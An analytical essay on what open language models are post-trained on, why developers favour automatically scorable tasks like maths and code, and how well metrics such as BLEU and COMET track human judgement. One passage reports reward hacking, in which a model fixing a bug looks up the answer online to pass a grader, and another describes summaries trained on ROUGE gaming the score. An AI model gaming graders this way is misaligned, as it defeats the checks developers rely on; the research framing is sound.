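Rufus-Air's training moves in stages from program checks to scores from a general reward model. Chang and colleagues began reinforcement learning with 121,161 reasoning prompts (48% maths, 36% science and 17% puzzles). They followed these with 29,405 coding problems, about 27,000 instruction-following tasks and three stages of tool use. The final stage, scored by the reward model, used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

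They say that none of the earlier stages explicitly evaluated the final response for harmful content, and the fine-tuning data has no safety category. In the instruction-following stage, they also reduced the number of conversations where the model should decline, to avoid teaching it to refuse too often. Harm therefore affected the reward only in the final stage, as part of a single score that also reflected helpfulness. The main results they report for that stage are win rates on difficult prompts and creative writing, neither of which shows whether the model became less harmful.

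None of the four recipes has a category for admitting uncertainty, avoiding flattery or giving advice that serves someone in the long run, though examples of these behaviours may appear under other headings. Olmo 3's tool-use data, for instance, includes conversations in which the model should decline because it lacks the information or tools it needs, and Mellum 2's includes a tool for asking the user to clarify a request. The judge for A.X K2's human-preference group scores accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness, so a reply that admits ignorance might gain on accuracy but lose on completeness. The behaviours may therefore be missing from the data, but proving this would require reading the examples.

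### How the unit changes the shares

Most of these figures count examples or prompts. Counting tokens, which are words or word fragments, gives very different results for fine-tuning.

| Model | Category | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | General | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| A.X K2 | Maths | 7.5% | 25.8% |
| A.X K2 | Safety | 0.88% | 0.14% |
| Rufus-Air | General tool use | 39.6% | 14.2% |
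| Rufus-Air | General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Rufus-Air | Maths | 12.7% | 29.4% |
| Rufus-Air | Coding with tools | 6.1% | 19.7% |

The difference arises because maths answers contain long chains of reasoning. In A.X K2's data, the average maths example has about 23,000 tokens and the average safety example about 1,000. The dataset has eight to nine times as many maths examples as safety examples, but more than 180 times as many maths tokens as safety tokens.

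Chang and colleagues argue that token counts better measure how much each category contributes to training, since fine-tuning trains the model to predict every token of an answer. This is reasonable, but counting tokens may exaggerate the dominance of maths. A model can learn from a short reply that it should refuse a certain request, while the ten-thousandth token of a proof may add very little.

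Counting distinct problems, which better reflects the effort that went into finding tasks, by contrast makes the emphasis on maths look much smaller than counting examples does. The largest source in Think's fine-tuning data has 752,997 maths examples, but it repeats each problem about 16 times with different answers. That leaves roughly 47,000 distinct problems, fewer than the 83,054 WildChat prompts in the same dataset.

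In reinforcement learning, the size of a dataset can also overstate how much of it the model trained on. Chang and colleagues prepared 29,405 coding problems, but they kept the model from the 33rd step of training. The first 23 steps used 128 problems each and the later steps used 64 each, for a total of about 3,600, or 12% of the set. The model attempted each of these problems 64 times. Ettinger and colleagues also discarded any prompt on which all of the model's attempts received the same score, because identical scores don't show which attempt to encourage.

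Counting prompts or distinct problems better shows what developers collect, while counting tokens or scored attempts comes closer to showing what training rewards. The preference for maths holds fairly well under either kind of count, since maths is the largest or joint-largest category in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3 and Mellum 2 and in Rufus-Air's first stage. Safety makes up a small share of fine-tuning by any of these measures, but the exact share varies greatly.

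### Comparison with what people ask for

Ettinger and colleagues built Instruct partly because people mostly use language models for general tasks such as seeking advice and recalling information, a finding they attribute to a 2025 study of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues. Neither task is a category in Instruct's reinforcement-learning data. The closest category is general chat, which makes up 29% of the data, and about a quarter of that is exam questions.

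WildChat gives another way to estimate how much of the training starts from real requests.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 4% | 20% | 7% |
| Instruct | 14% | 12% | 11% |

WildChat supplies at most about one prompt in seven, even for Instruct. These figures are a low estimate of the share of real requests because they leave out other sources that may contain some.

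The requests that remain are also a selective sample. For reinforcement learning, the team kept only English conversations that didn't need maths, code or similar reasoning. They found a great deal of role-play, with one character appearing 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 prompts, and limited each character to ten appearances. In fine-tuning they removed or reduced topics such as requests for images, and in preference training they capped WildChat at 35% of the mix. Many of these decisions are sensible, since a text model can't draw and a dataset doesn't need a thousand conversations with the same character, but the filters also removed most of the role-play, which people evidently want from chatbots.

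A mismatch between training and use can be reasonable. A model may already recall facts well after pretraining, while a difficult proof may take thousands of attempts to learn. Some requests, such as a question from someone in danger, also matter more than their frequency suggests. The comparison shows that ordinary advice receives a small share of the rewards in Olmo 3, but not whether the advice is worse as a result.

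The test results that developers publish have a similar balance. The main results for the larger Think model contain 17 scores, of which ten are for maths, reasoning or code, one for chat and one for safety. A.X K2's main comparison with other models covers 19 benchmarks and Rufus-Air's covers 20, and neither includes a safety benchmark.

There are some exceptions. Kojic and colleagues report safety results for Mellum 2. Baek and colleagues also tested A.X K2 on 836 questions about manufacturing, 166 of which had no answer in the information provided, so the model should have declined to answer them. It scored 61 out of 100 on these, the best of the six models compared. Admitting ignorance can therefore be scored when someone has written questions known to be unanswerable, but a team that looked only at the main tables would have little reason to collect more tasks of this kind.

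### Why a share does not measure influence

A model may need very little data to learn a simple fact or habit, so a small share of safety examples in a dataset doesn't prove that its developers neglected safety. Early versions of Mellum 2 consistently introduced themselves as an assistant developed by Google, even though the team had used no Google models to generate its data. Kojic and colleagues added a small set of conversations about the model's identity, repeated three times, so that it would give the right name. Olmo 3's Think version has just 290 prompts about identity among more than two million fine-tuning examples.

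While choosing Instruct's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues found that including more code prompts lowered the model's scores on code. They concluded that a prompt's topic doesn't reliably indicate what the model learns from a pair of answers, because that depends on how the answers differ.

Safety scores in the larger Olmo 3 models show even more clearly that the categories in a dataset may not predict how behaviour changes. Instruct's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during preference training, although 10% of the prompts were about safety. Think's score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 in the first release after reinforcement learning, and then to 83.6 in a version with about three times as many training steps, although its reinforcement-learning data had no safety category. The changes in the smaller models were only a few points, so this isn't a general pattern. The rise in Think's score could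 be due to transfer, or some WildChat prompts may have been harmful requests on which the judge scored safer replies higher. Ettinger and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate these explanations.

A category's share of a dataset also doesn't measure how carefully a team prepared the data. A.X K2's fine-tuning set has few safety examples, but Baek and colleagues wrote them using 50 safety specifications, each for a particular combination of subject and task. They then removed examples that gave dangerous help or refused too much. By contrast, Chang and colleagues used only public datasets for fine-tuning and wrote no new responses.

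The four recipes overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Mellum 2 takes some of its maths problems from Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, and Rufus-Air takes 11% of its coding problems from the same project. Olmo 3, Mellum 2 and Rufus-Air all use material from Nemotron, a collection released by the chip company Nvidia. This reuse could strengthen the bias towards checkable tasks, because once one team has published thousands of problems with answers or tests, every other team can add them with little effort. But safety data can spread this way too, as Rufus-Air's use of HH-RLHF shows.

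These counts may not represent the most widely used models, whose developers rarely publish comparable figures. Chang and colleagues complain that even reports on models with public weights tend to omit details another team would need. They relied on public data and commissioned no new human annotation. A company with a larger budget could pay for far more human comparisons and specialist safety work, or for still more maths and code.

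## Why developers choose the tasks they train on

Much of the published training data is maths and code, which are easy to score, but developers could have chosen them for other reasons. Customers pay for help with programming, researchers may hope that practice at maths improves reasoning in general, and both subjects are common in the benchmarks that companies use to compare models. Developers' rules for accepting tasks and interviews with people who buy and sell tasks give some direct evidence of motive. The most useful evidence comes from tasks that are easy to score but in little demand, or in demand but hard to score.

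### Rules for accepting a task

The Olmo 3 team wanted every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data to allow an automatic check of "correctness or general quality". "General quality" covers anything a judge model can score, so the rule would allow advice that a judge model scores immediately but exclude advice scored by its results a year later. The rule therefore can't explain why programs, rather than judge models, score responses to 80% of the prompts for the Think version.

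The way the team chose datasets explains more. They trained an intermediate version of the model on one dataset at a time, watched its test scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and put the most promising datasets into the final mix. Maths and instruction following seemed the most effective at raising scores on the team's tests, but nearly all of those tests rely on answer keys, unit tests or format rules, so a dataset that made the model more tactful would probably have shown little benefit. The team also concentrated on maths when trying out changes to the training algorithm, so they developed their methods largely on a subject that is easy to score automatically.

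An experiment from an earlier stage of the same project shows that changing only the tests can change which data a team selects. To decide how much of each topic to include in pretraining, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures of text. They fitted equations that predicted each test score from the mixture, then picked the mixture with the best predicted average. For web pages, this greatly increased the share of science, maths and software. When the team switched to tests that emphasised question answering, maths or coding, the same procedure chose mixtures that favoured that ability. Pretraining doesn't use rewards, so this isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

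An academic project, *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025), used a stricter rule. It had a model prepare for a particular test by practising on similar tasks from a pool. It defines a training task as a prompt paired with a function that returns 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, so a request without such a function doesn't count as a task. The pool's roughly 265,000 tasks are maths problems with numerical answers, coding problems with unit tests, and questions on subjects from natural science to history, for which a small model decides whether an attempt means the same as the reference answer.

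Hübotter and colleagues removed tasks with empty answers and coding tasks with fewer than five unit tests, to make the training signal reliable. The five-test filter is helpful evidence because it operates within a single subject, so demand for coding can't explain which problems it keeps. It would exclude a problem with four tests even if that problem were as useful to programmers as one with five. The filter is also sensible, since a wrong program can more easily pass a short set of tests.

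The Olmo 3 team faced the same difficulty with coding problems that lacked usable tests. For each problem, they had a model write a solution and a set of tests, kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. This makes tasks easy to produce, but if the solution failed a test because the solution was wrong, the team deleted a correct test.

### What buyers and sellers say

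For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks for them. A training task is an instruction with a grader, which is usually automatic. The model attempts the task in an environment, such as a folder of code or a copy of a shopping website.

A researcher at one of the newer laboratories said that coding, and to some extent maths, had started the field and that these were still the most plentiful tasks. Maths problems are easy to produce because they need a known answer but no simulated website or software. But one interviewee thought that maths might be shrinking, and the founder of an environment company said that maths tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. If developers chose tasks only because they were easy to score, maths should be among the last subjects to shrink.

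The interviews and other reports that Barber and Denain cite give a rough idea of prices.

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Computing power used to train on one task | $2,400 |
| A contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

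A grader that costs almost nothing to run can therefore be expensive to obtain. If a task costs $1,000 and a model attempts it 64 times, that is about $16 an attempt, roughly what Yang and colleagues' lawyers cost per judgement. Adding a share of a $300,000 environment that supports 300 tasks would double it. But the automatic grader scores each attempt almost immediately and the laboratory can reuse it on every later model, and laboratories seem to be paying for that speed and reuse.

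Money may not be the main limit either. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Interviewees said the harder problem was making more tasks without letting quality fall. Experts are fairly easy to find, but somebody has to manage them and check that they aren't handing in a language model's work.

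Interviewees mentioned resistance to reward hacking more than any other quality. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the same code, so builders revise a grader many times before a high score reliably means that the model did the work.

A usable task also needs the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from attempts that all succeed or all fail. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. One person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. Developers need a grader to measure these rates before training starts, so the lack of an automatic score makes it hard to choose tasks of the right difficulty as well as to reward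 the behaviour.

The main area of growth, besides coding, was office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. One founder expected it to "explode" because laboratories concentrate on what is both valuable and quantifiable. This is the clearest statement of motive in the interviews. Office tasks weren't especially easy to score to begin with, but companies are paying to build copies of office software so that a program can check the result. This suggests that demand can lead to new scorers as well as result from existing ones.

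Some valuable qualities are hard to score even in coding. One researcher pointed out that many programs may pass the same unit tests although some are better designed. Customers presumably want the better design, but the tests give it no extra reward. However, an interviewee said that supervised fine-tuning is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not, so developers may train hard-to-score behaviours at another stage instead of dropping them.

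These accounts are limited evidence about alignment. Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have an interest in predicting growth. Barber and Denain also note that the industry tends to treat training on human preferences or written principles as a separate category, often handled by different people. Their interviews therefore mostly concern training for skills, and we can't learn from them how laboratories choose tasks to train honesty or harm avoidance.

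### Whether ease of checking governs progress

Several writers claim more broadly that AI improves fastest wherever a machine can check its work. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. A new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

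Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, not just marked right or wrong.

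A coding exercise with thorough tests has at least the first four properties. Advice meant to help someone over a year can't be checked quickly, and it probably has no objectively right answer, since people disagree about what a good outcome is. Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check, such as writing an answer key for a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. The environment companies sell much the same kind of preparation.

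As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few well-known benchmarks that are hard to verify, so the record can't show whether AI would have improved more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks. The law also concerns how easy training is, so it explains developers' choices only if they prefer tasks on which training works well. They probably do, but then some of the skew may be an efficient use of effort. The skew becomes a distortion when a behaviour gets less training than its value justifies, even allowing for the extra difficulty.

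In his November 2025 post *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy gives three conditions for a model to practise a task. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. He expects other abilities to depend on imitation or on generalisation from tasks that meet these conditions, and he treats such generalisation as largely a matter of hope.

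He later qualified this view. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a language model wrote from a talk and which he posted after reading, gives a rough formula for where a model becomes unusually capable:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

His example is chess, which GPT-4 played better than its predecessor, perhaps largely because OpenAI had added much more chess data. Chess was just as easy to score before, so verifiability can't explain the improvement. The formula is hard to test, however, because its terms influence each other. Laboratories may give a task more attention because it is verifiable or valuable.

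In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that a task must also be "grindable", meaning a model can attempt it many times in parallel from the same starting point. His evidence is the slow progress of models that operate ordinary websites and apps. Checking whether a model ordered the right item is easy, but a thousand copies can't all practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. He acknowledges other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the large amount of context that video takes up.

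This is close to Karpathy's requirement that a model can start again and make many attempts, but the website example shows why it matters separately from scoring. It also fits the prices that laboratories pay for copies of websites. Winning an election or building a business has a fairly clear result, but nobody can repeat it a thousand times to find out which decisions helped. The result of personal advice is hard to judge, and nobody can repeat the attempt with the same user in the same situation.

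In *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026), David Hall of Open Athena, a developer of open models, offers a historical reason why software came first. He argues that pretraining could draw on documents that people had already put online for other purposes. Post-training needs tasks that a machine can repeat, each with a starting situation, a goal, tools and a grader, and people rarely record their work in that form. Programmers, however, had been saving all of these for decades. Version control preserves old states of the code, GitHub discussions record what somebody wanted, and tests show whether a change worked.

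Even so, most recorded software work is unusable. SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a described problem and changed a test. About 80% of those failed for reasons such as missing software or errors when the code ran, which left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original number. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found faults in about a sixth of them.

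These losses, like the five-test filter, help to separate the effect of scoring from the effect of demand on which tasks are chosen. Somebody wanted the discarded changes enough to write them, and project maintainers had accepted many of them. They dropped out because nobody could recreate the situation or grade the result. SWE-bench is a test, not a training set, but anyone turning old code into training tasks would face the same difficulties.

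### Separating the explanations

Ease of scoring and demand often coincide, so the informative cases are those in which they differ.

| Behaviour | Easy to score? | Direct demand from users? | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Yes | Probably little | Olmo 3's team left them out of reinforcement learning, but JetBrains included them |
| Competition maths | Yes | Probably little | Used it heavily, though its share may be shrinking |
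| Office software tasks | After costly preparation | Yes | Expanded them quickly |
| Well-designed code | No | Yes | Relied largely on tests that miss design |
| Admitting ignorance | Sometimes | Unclear | Gave it no category in the four recipes |

Customer demand explains the training on coding and office work well, but not why maths is the largest category in the reinforcement-learning data for JetBrains's programming model. It also doesn't easily explain why only a small share of training starts from ordinary requests for advice, although a programmer may bring in much more money than someone asking for advice. Figures showing revenue and training for each type of use would help to settle this.

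Developers may train models on maths because they hope the skills will transfer to other tasks. Dwarkesh describes the laboratories' central bet as training models on millions of verifiable tasks and expecting them to learn to solve problems in general. This hope would also explain why developers drop easily scored tasks that don't seem to help, as the Olmo 3 team did with puzzles and limits on response length. But a developer who hoped to improve general reasoning could also train a model to negotiate or plan an essay. The hope of transfer therefore better explains why developers keep maths than why most of the tasks they considered were checkable in the first place.

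Laboratories also want coding models for internal use, because their researchers write a lot of code. Barber and Denain mention that some laboratories build tasks in-house where their staff have expertise, such as AI research, and that one company's public list of wanted environments includes speeding up the training of a small language model. Better coding models could also build the copies of websites needed to train other skills. None of the interviewees quoted says that coding came first because of internal use, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because laboratories like to keep their training priorities confidential. If the motive is strong, their private data should favour running experiments and training models over the programming most customers need.

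Benchmark prestige is harder to treat as a separate explanation. Karpathy includes benchmark pressure among the forces that shape models, and the Olmo 3 team's mixing experiment shows how tests can influence which data developers choose. But benchmarks often become popular partly because they are cheap to score, so developers who follow them are still responding indirectly to cheap scoring. If developers trained hard for a prestigious benchmark that required expensive expert marking, that would be better evidence that prestige matters in its own right.

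The evidence best fits a two-step process. A task usually needs an automatic score to be used in reinforcement learning, and developers then choose among the eligible tasks for their value, their effect on benchmarks or their likely transfer to other tasks. When a task is valuable enough, developers will pay to make it eligible. The A.X K2 team left maths and code out of reinforcement learning, which shows that developers don't always choose the tasks that are easiest to score.

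The cost of scoring doesn't seem to explain every omission. None of the four recipes has a category for admitting ignorance, although developers can score it with unanswerable questions like those in the A.X K2 team's manufacturing test, and writing more of them would cost far less than copying Slack. Low priority seems a more likely reason than cost, perhaps because customers rarely ask for the behaviour and many tests favour guessing. If so, a cheaper scorer would do little unless a developer also decided that the behaviour was worth training.

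## How well automatic text metrics track human judgement

Machine translation has the longest record of using automatic metrics in place of human judgement. The field has relied on them since 2002, and researchers have checked them against human ratings almost every year. Researchers have also trained systems on these metrics, which shows what happens when a score that agrees fairly well with human ratings becomes the training target.

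### Counting shared words

BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002, compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations, called references. It finds the share of the machine's words that also appear in a reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of pairs, and so on. BP is a penalty for short translations, which could otherwise score well by including only a few words likely to match. It equals 1 if the translation is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if not, where c is the length of the translation and r the length of the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply them by 100 and report them as BLEU points.

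Suppose the reference is "the patient should not take this medicine with food". One system outputs "the patient should take this medicine with food", which drops one word and reverses the advice. Another outputs "the patient should not eat when taking this medicine", which keeps the meaning.

| | Near-copy without "not" | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 8 of 8 | 6 of 9 |
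| Pairs | 6 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Runs of three | 4 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Runs of four | 2 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Length penalty (BP) | 0.88 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The dangerous translation wins easily, because BLEU gives "not" no more weight than "the".

ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. ROUGE also gives the wrong translation a higher score here, because the near-copy contains eight of the reference's nine words and six of its eight pairs, while the paraphrase contains six words and four pairs.

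Real systems produce similar cases. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, compare two translations of an Arabic sentence about Iran's foreign minister boycotting a conference. The first, from the system with the second-highest BLEU score in a 2005 competition, omits that he would stay away. The second, from the entry ranked first by human judges and sixth by BLEU, has the right meaning but uses "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott". The two translations share a similar number of words and phrases with the reference, but judges scored the first 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it kept, and the second 5 and 4.

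BLEU is also largely insensitive to the order of phrases. Another translation in the competition had 18 words and punctuation marks, and ten of its neighbouring pairs matched a reference. Cutting the sentence wherever a pair fails to match leaves eight pieces. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that these pieces can be put in any order without lowering the score. That gives 8! = 40,320 versions, nearly all of them nonsense.

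### Metrics trained on human ratings

Learned metrics use a model to predict how a human would rate a text, instead of counting matching words. COMET, one of the best known, takes the original sentence, the machine's translation and the reference as input. A pretrained multilingual model converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a second network, trained on past human ratings, uses these lists to calculate a score. A paraphrase can therefore score well even if it shares few words with the reference. One version, COMET-src, doesn't need a reference.

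Newer metrics start from general language models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a metric adapted from Google's Gemma 3 and trained on several types of human rating at once, with a label in each input to indicate which type to predict.

Learned metrics closely resemble reward models, since developers train both on human judgements. Scoring a translation is easier than scoring a piece of advice, because a metric can compare the translation with the original, whereas a reward model can check the advice only against the user's request. Problems with learned metrics are therefore likely to affect reward models too, perhaps more severely.

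Learned metrics are also harder to inspect than metrics that count matching words and phrases, such as BLEU. When a BLEU score falls, a developer can see which phrases stopped matching. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues warn in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) that a learned metric may pick up biases from its training data or score fluent translations above accurate ones, and that these faults are hard to diagnose.

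### Judging systems and judging sentences

Researchers usually test a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

To calculate a system-level correlation, researchers average each system's metric scores and human ratings over a test set, then correlate the averages across systems. For a segment-level correlation, they compare the scores and ratings of individual outputs, usually sentences. System-level correlations tend to be higher because averaging cancels random errors. A metric that scores one sentence too low and the next too high can still rank two systems correctly.

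Reinforcement learning rewards individual outputs, so segment-level agreement is more relevant to training. Random errors partly cancel during training too, because a model learns from many thousands of scores. But averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, such as BLEU's bias towards the exact wording of the reference, and a model can learn to exploit them.

In the broadest survey of BLEU, *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations with human evaluation from 34 papers. Using thresholds from medical research, he called a correlation high at 0.85 or above, medium from 0.70 to 0.85, and low below that. For machine translation, system-level correlations were mostly medium or high, but segment-level correlations were poor. Both kinds were poor for systems that generate other types of text. He concluded that BLEU is useful for weeding out bad ideas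 while developing a translation system, but not for judging single texts or showing that a new method works.

Even the system-level results vary widely. WMT, the main annual machine translation conference, reported BLEU's correlation with human rankings of German-to-English news translation every year from 2007 to 2016. It ranged from 0.12 (in 2008) to 0.90 (in 2013). For English to German, it ranged from −0.43 to 0.83. The languages and type of text stayed the same, so Reiter suspects that the correlation depends on details such as which systems entered. That makes it hard to predict whether BLEU will work in a new setting.

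Better metrics haven't eliminated the gap between evaluating whole systems and evaluating individual segments. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models did well at ranking translation systems, but older metrics that use a reference translation did better on individual segments. Results also varied widely between languages.

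However, good system-level scoring has become cheaper. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that open models with under 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics did. The title of the 2026 WMT findings, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme, also describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators".

### How one poor system can inflate a correlation

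A high system-level correlation may mean only that a metric can recognise a terrible system. Suppose five translation systems receive these scores:

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 32 |
| B | 71 | 30 |
| C | 72 | 30 |
| D | 73 | 32 |
| E | 40 | 15 |

The correlation across all five systems is 0.99, but without system E it is exactly 0. The metric can be used to detect that E is broken, but not to choose among the other four, which is the choice a developer faces.

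In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) used data from the 2019 WMT competition to recalculate the correlations between automatic metrics and human ratings after removing outliers, meaning systems whose human ratings were far from the median. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were outliers.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
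| ESIM, a learned metric | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2, which uses no reference | 0.92 | −0.01 |

With the outliers included, BLEU seemed to track human judgement almost as well as ESIM, and YiSi-2 seemed to track it reasonably well. But YiSi-2 had no relationship with human judgement once the outliers were removed.

Removing an outlier can also make a metric look more accurate than it is. In the 2005 competition that Callison-Burch and colleagues studied, BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in how well seven entries preserved meaning, but 87% once they left out one unusually good entry. BLEU failed on that entry, which people who spoke only English had helped produce by choosing between machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. It ranked the other six well, but those were all statistical systems of the same type, and most had been tuned with BLEU.

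The unusual entry is more informative than the others for anyone who wants to train on a metric. Training can change a model until its outputs look unlike those of any system in the original study, so a metric that works only on familiar systems may stop working partway through training.

The correlation also doesn't show how often a metric gets a practical decision wrong. Mathur and colleagues compared pairs of systems and found that a gain of one or two BLEU points, typical of published papers, corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time. Even when the gap was three to five points, human raters saw no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. More than half of the wrong decisions made by any one of the five metrics they compared were also made by the other four, so checking a BLEU gain with a second metric is less reassuring than it seems.

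### Decisions to ship a system

Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft studied metrics as companies use them, to choose the better of two translation systems. They gathered 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems, covering 101 languages. Bilingual raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the original text, without seeing a reference translation. The researchers then counted how often each metric gave a higher score to the same system as the raters did.

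| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | The 1,717 pairs with a significant human preference |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| COMET-src | 83.2% | 95.3% |
| ChrF, which counts runs of characters | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Picking the better of two systems at random would match the human raters' preference 50% of the time. Many of BLEU's disagreements with the raters were over systems so similar that the raters' own preference could be chance, but BLEU still scored the worse system higher in 203 of the 1,717 pairs where the preference was clear. It did particularly badly on transcripts of parliamentary discussion, where it matched the raters in 62% of 78 pairs, compared with 94% for COMET.

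This is good evidence that learned metrics track human judgement better than word counts do. It also shows how developers can lose good versions of a system by relying on word counts. Microsoft's developers used BLEU as their main automatic guide and sent a new version for human rating only if its BLEU score had improved. The raters therefore never saw versions that people would have liked but that scored worse on BLEU.

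Kocmi and colleagues looked for the effects of this filtering by comparing two groups of decisions. The first group were choices between successive Microsoft systems, where the candidates had already been filtered using BLEU. The second were choices between Microsoft's systems and those of outside companies, where they hadn't. BLEU agreed with the raters in 99.4% of cases in the filtered group, the highest of all twelve metrics, and 90.7% in the unfiltered group. COMET agreed with them in 98.1% and 98.4% of cases, respectively.

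BLEU probably looked so accurate in the filtered group because the versions that would have revealed its mistakes were missing. Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence, since the versions that passed the filter may simply have been easy for any metric to judge. Settling this would require human ratings of the rejected versions. But if their explanation is right, a metric can distort development even when no one trains on it, and that distortion can make the metric look more reliable. The same could happen when an AI developer uses automatic tests to decide which versions of a chatbot people try.

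### Training on the metric

Training on a metric puts more pressure on it than using it to choose between finished systems, because training can change the model in whatever way raises the score. The statistical systems of 2005 had few settings to tune, which limited what they could exploit, whereas neural networks can change in far more ways.

Google first trained its 2016 neural translation system to predict human translations, then used reinforcement learning to raise a score closely related to BLEU. For English to French, the extra training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. The gain in BLEU therefore wasn't evidence of a gain in quality, though the result doesn't show that the training was harmful, because raters might not have noticed a real improvement that small.

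Paulus and colleagues (2017) found a clearer loss when they trained a model to summarise news articles. They compared ordinary training, which teaches the model to predict the next word of a human summary, with reinforcement learning on ROUGE and a mixture of the two. People then rated the summaries' readability out of 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.3 | 6.8 |
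| ROUGE only | 41.2 | 4.2 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.0 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest score and by far the least readable summaries. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary, and a summary can contain the right words but be unpleasant to read or even ungrammatical. The model trained on both ROUGE and predicting human sentences gained about half as much ROUGE and lost no readability, presumably because predicting human sentences kept it writing like a person. So a flawed metric can still be useful if another part of the training preserves the qualities it doesn't measure.

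Better metrics can also make better training targets. Direct Quality Optimization, a method described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation model on preferences from a learned quality metric instead of from people. Human evaluation confirmed that the translations improved. They improved in all the languages the model covered, even when the extra training used only some of them.

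### Choosing outputs with the metric that scores them

A developer can also exploit a metric without changing the model, by having the system produce many translations of a sentence and using the metric to choose one. In a common version called minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system uses the metric to compare each candidate with the others and selects the one most similar to the rest on average. If the developer then reports the same metric's score for the chosen translations, that score will overstate their quality.

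Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a translation plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71, just inside Reiter's medium range. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, its score will be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above average. Selecting by the metric improves quality, but half of the apparent gain is error.

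The problem is worse if the metric gives a few bad translations very high scores, because choosing the top-scoring candidate will tend to select them. This becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

Kovacs and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared such gains with human ratings and found that neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations chosen using the same metric, and even of those chosen using a different neural metric. Human raters preferred translations chosen using a combination of metrics, probably because several metrics are less likely than one to overrate the same translation.

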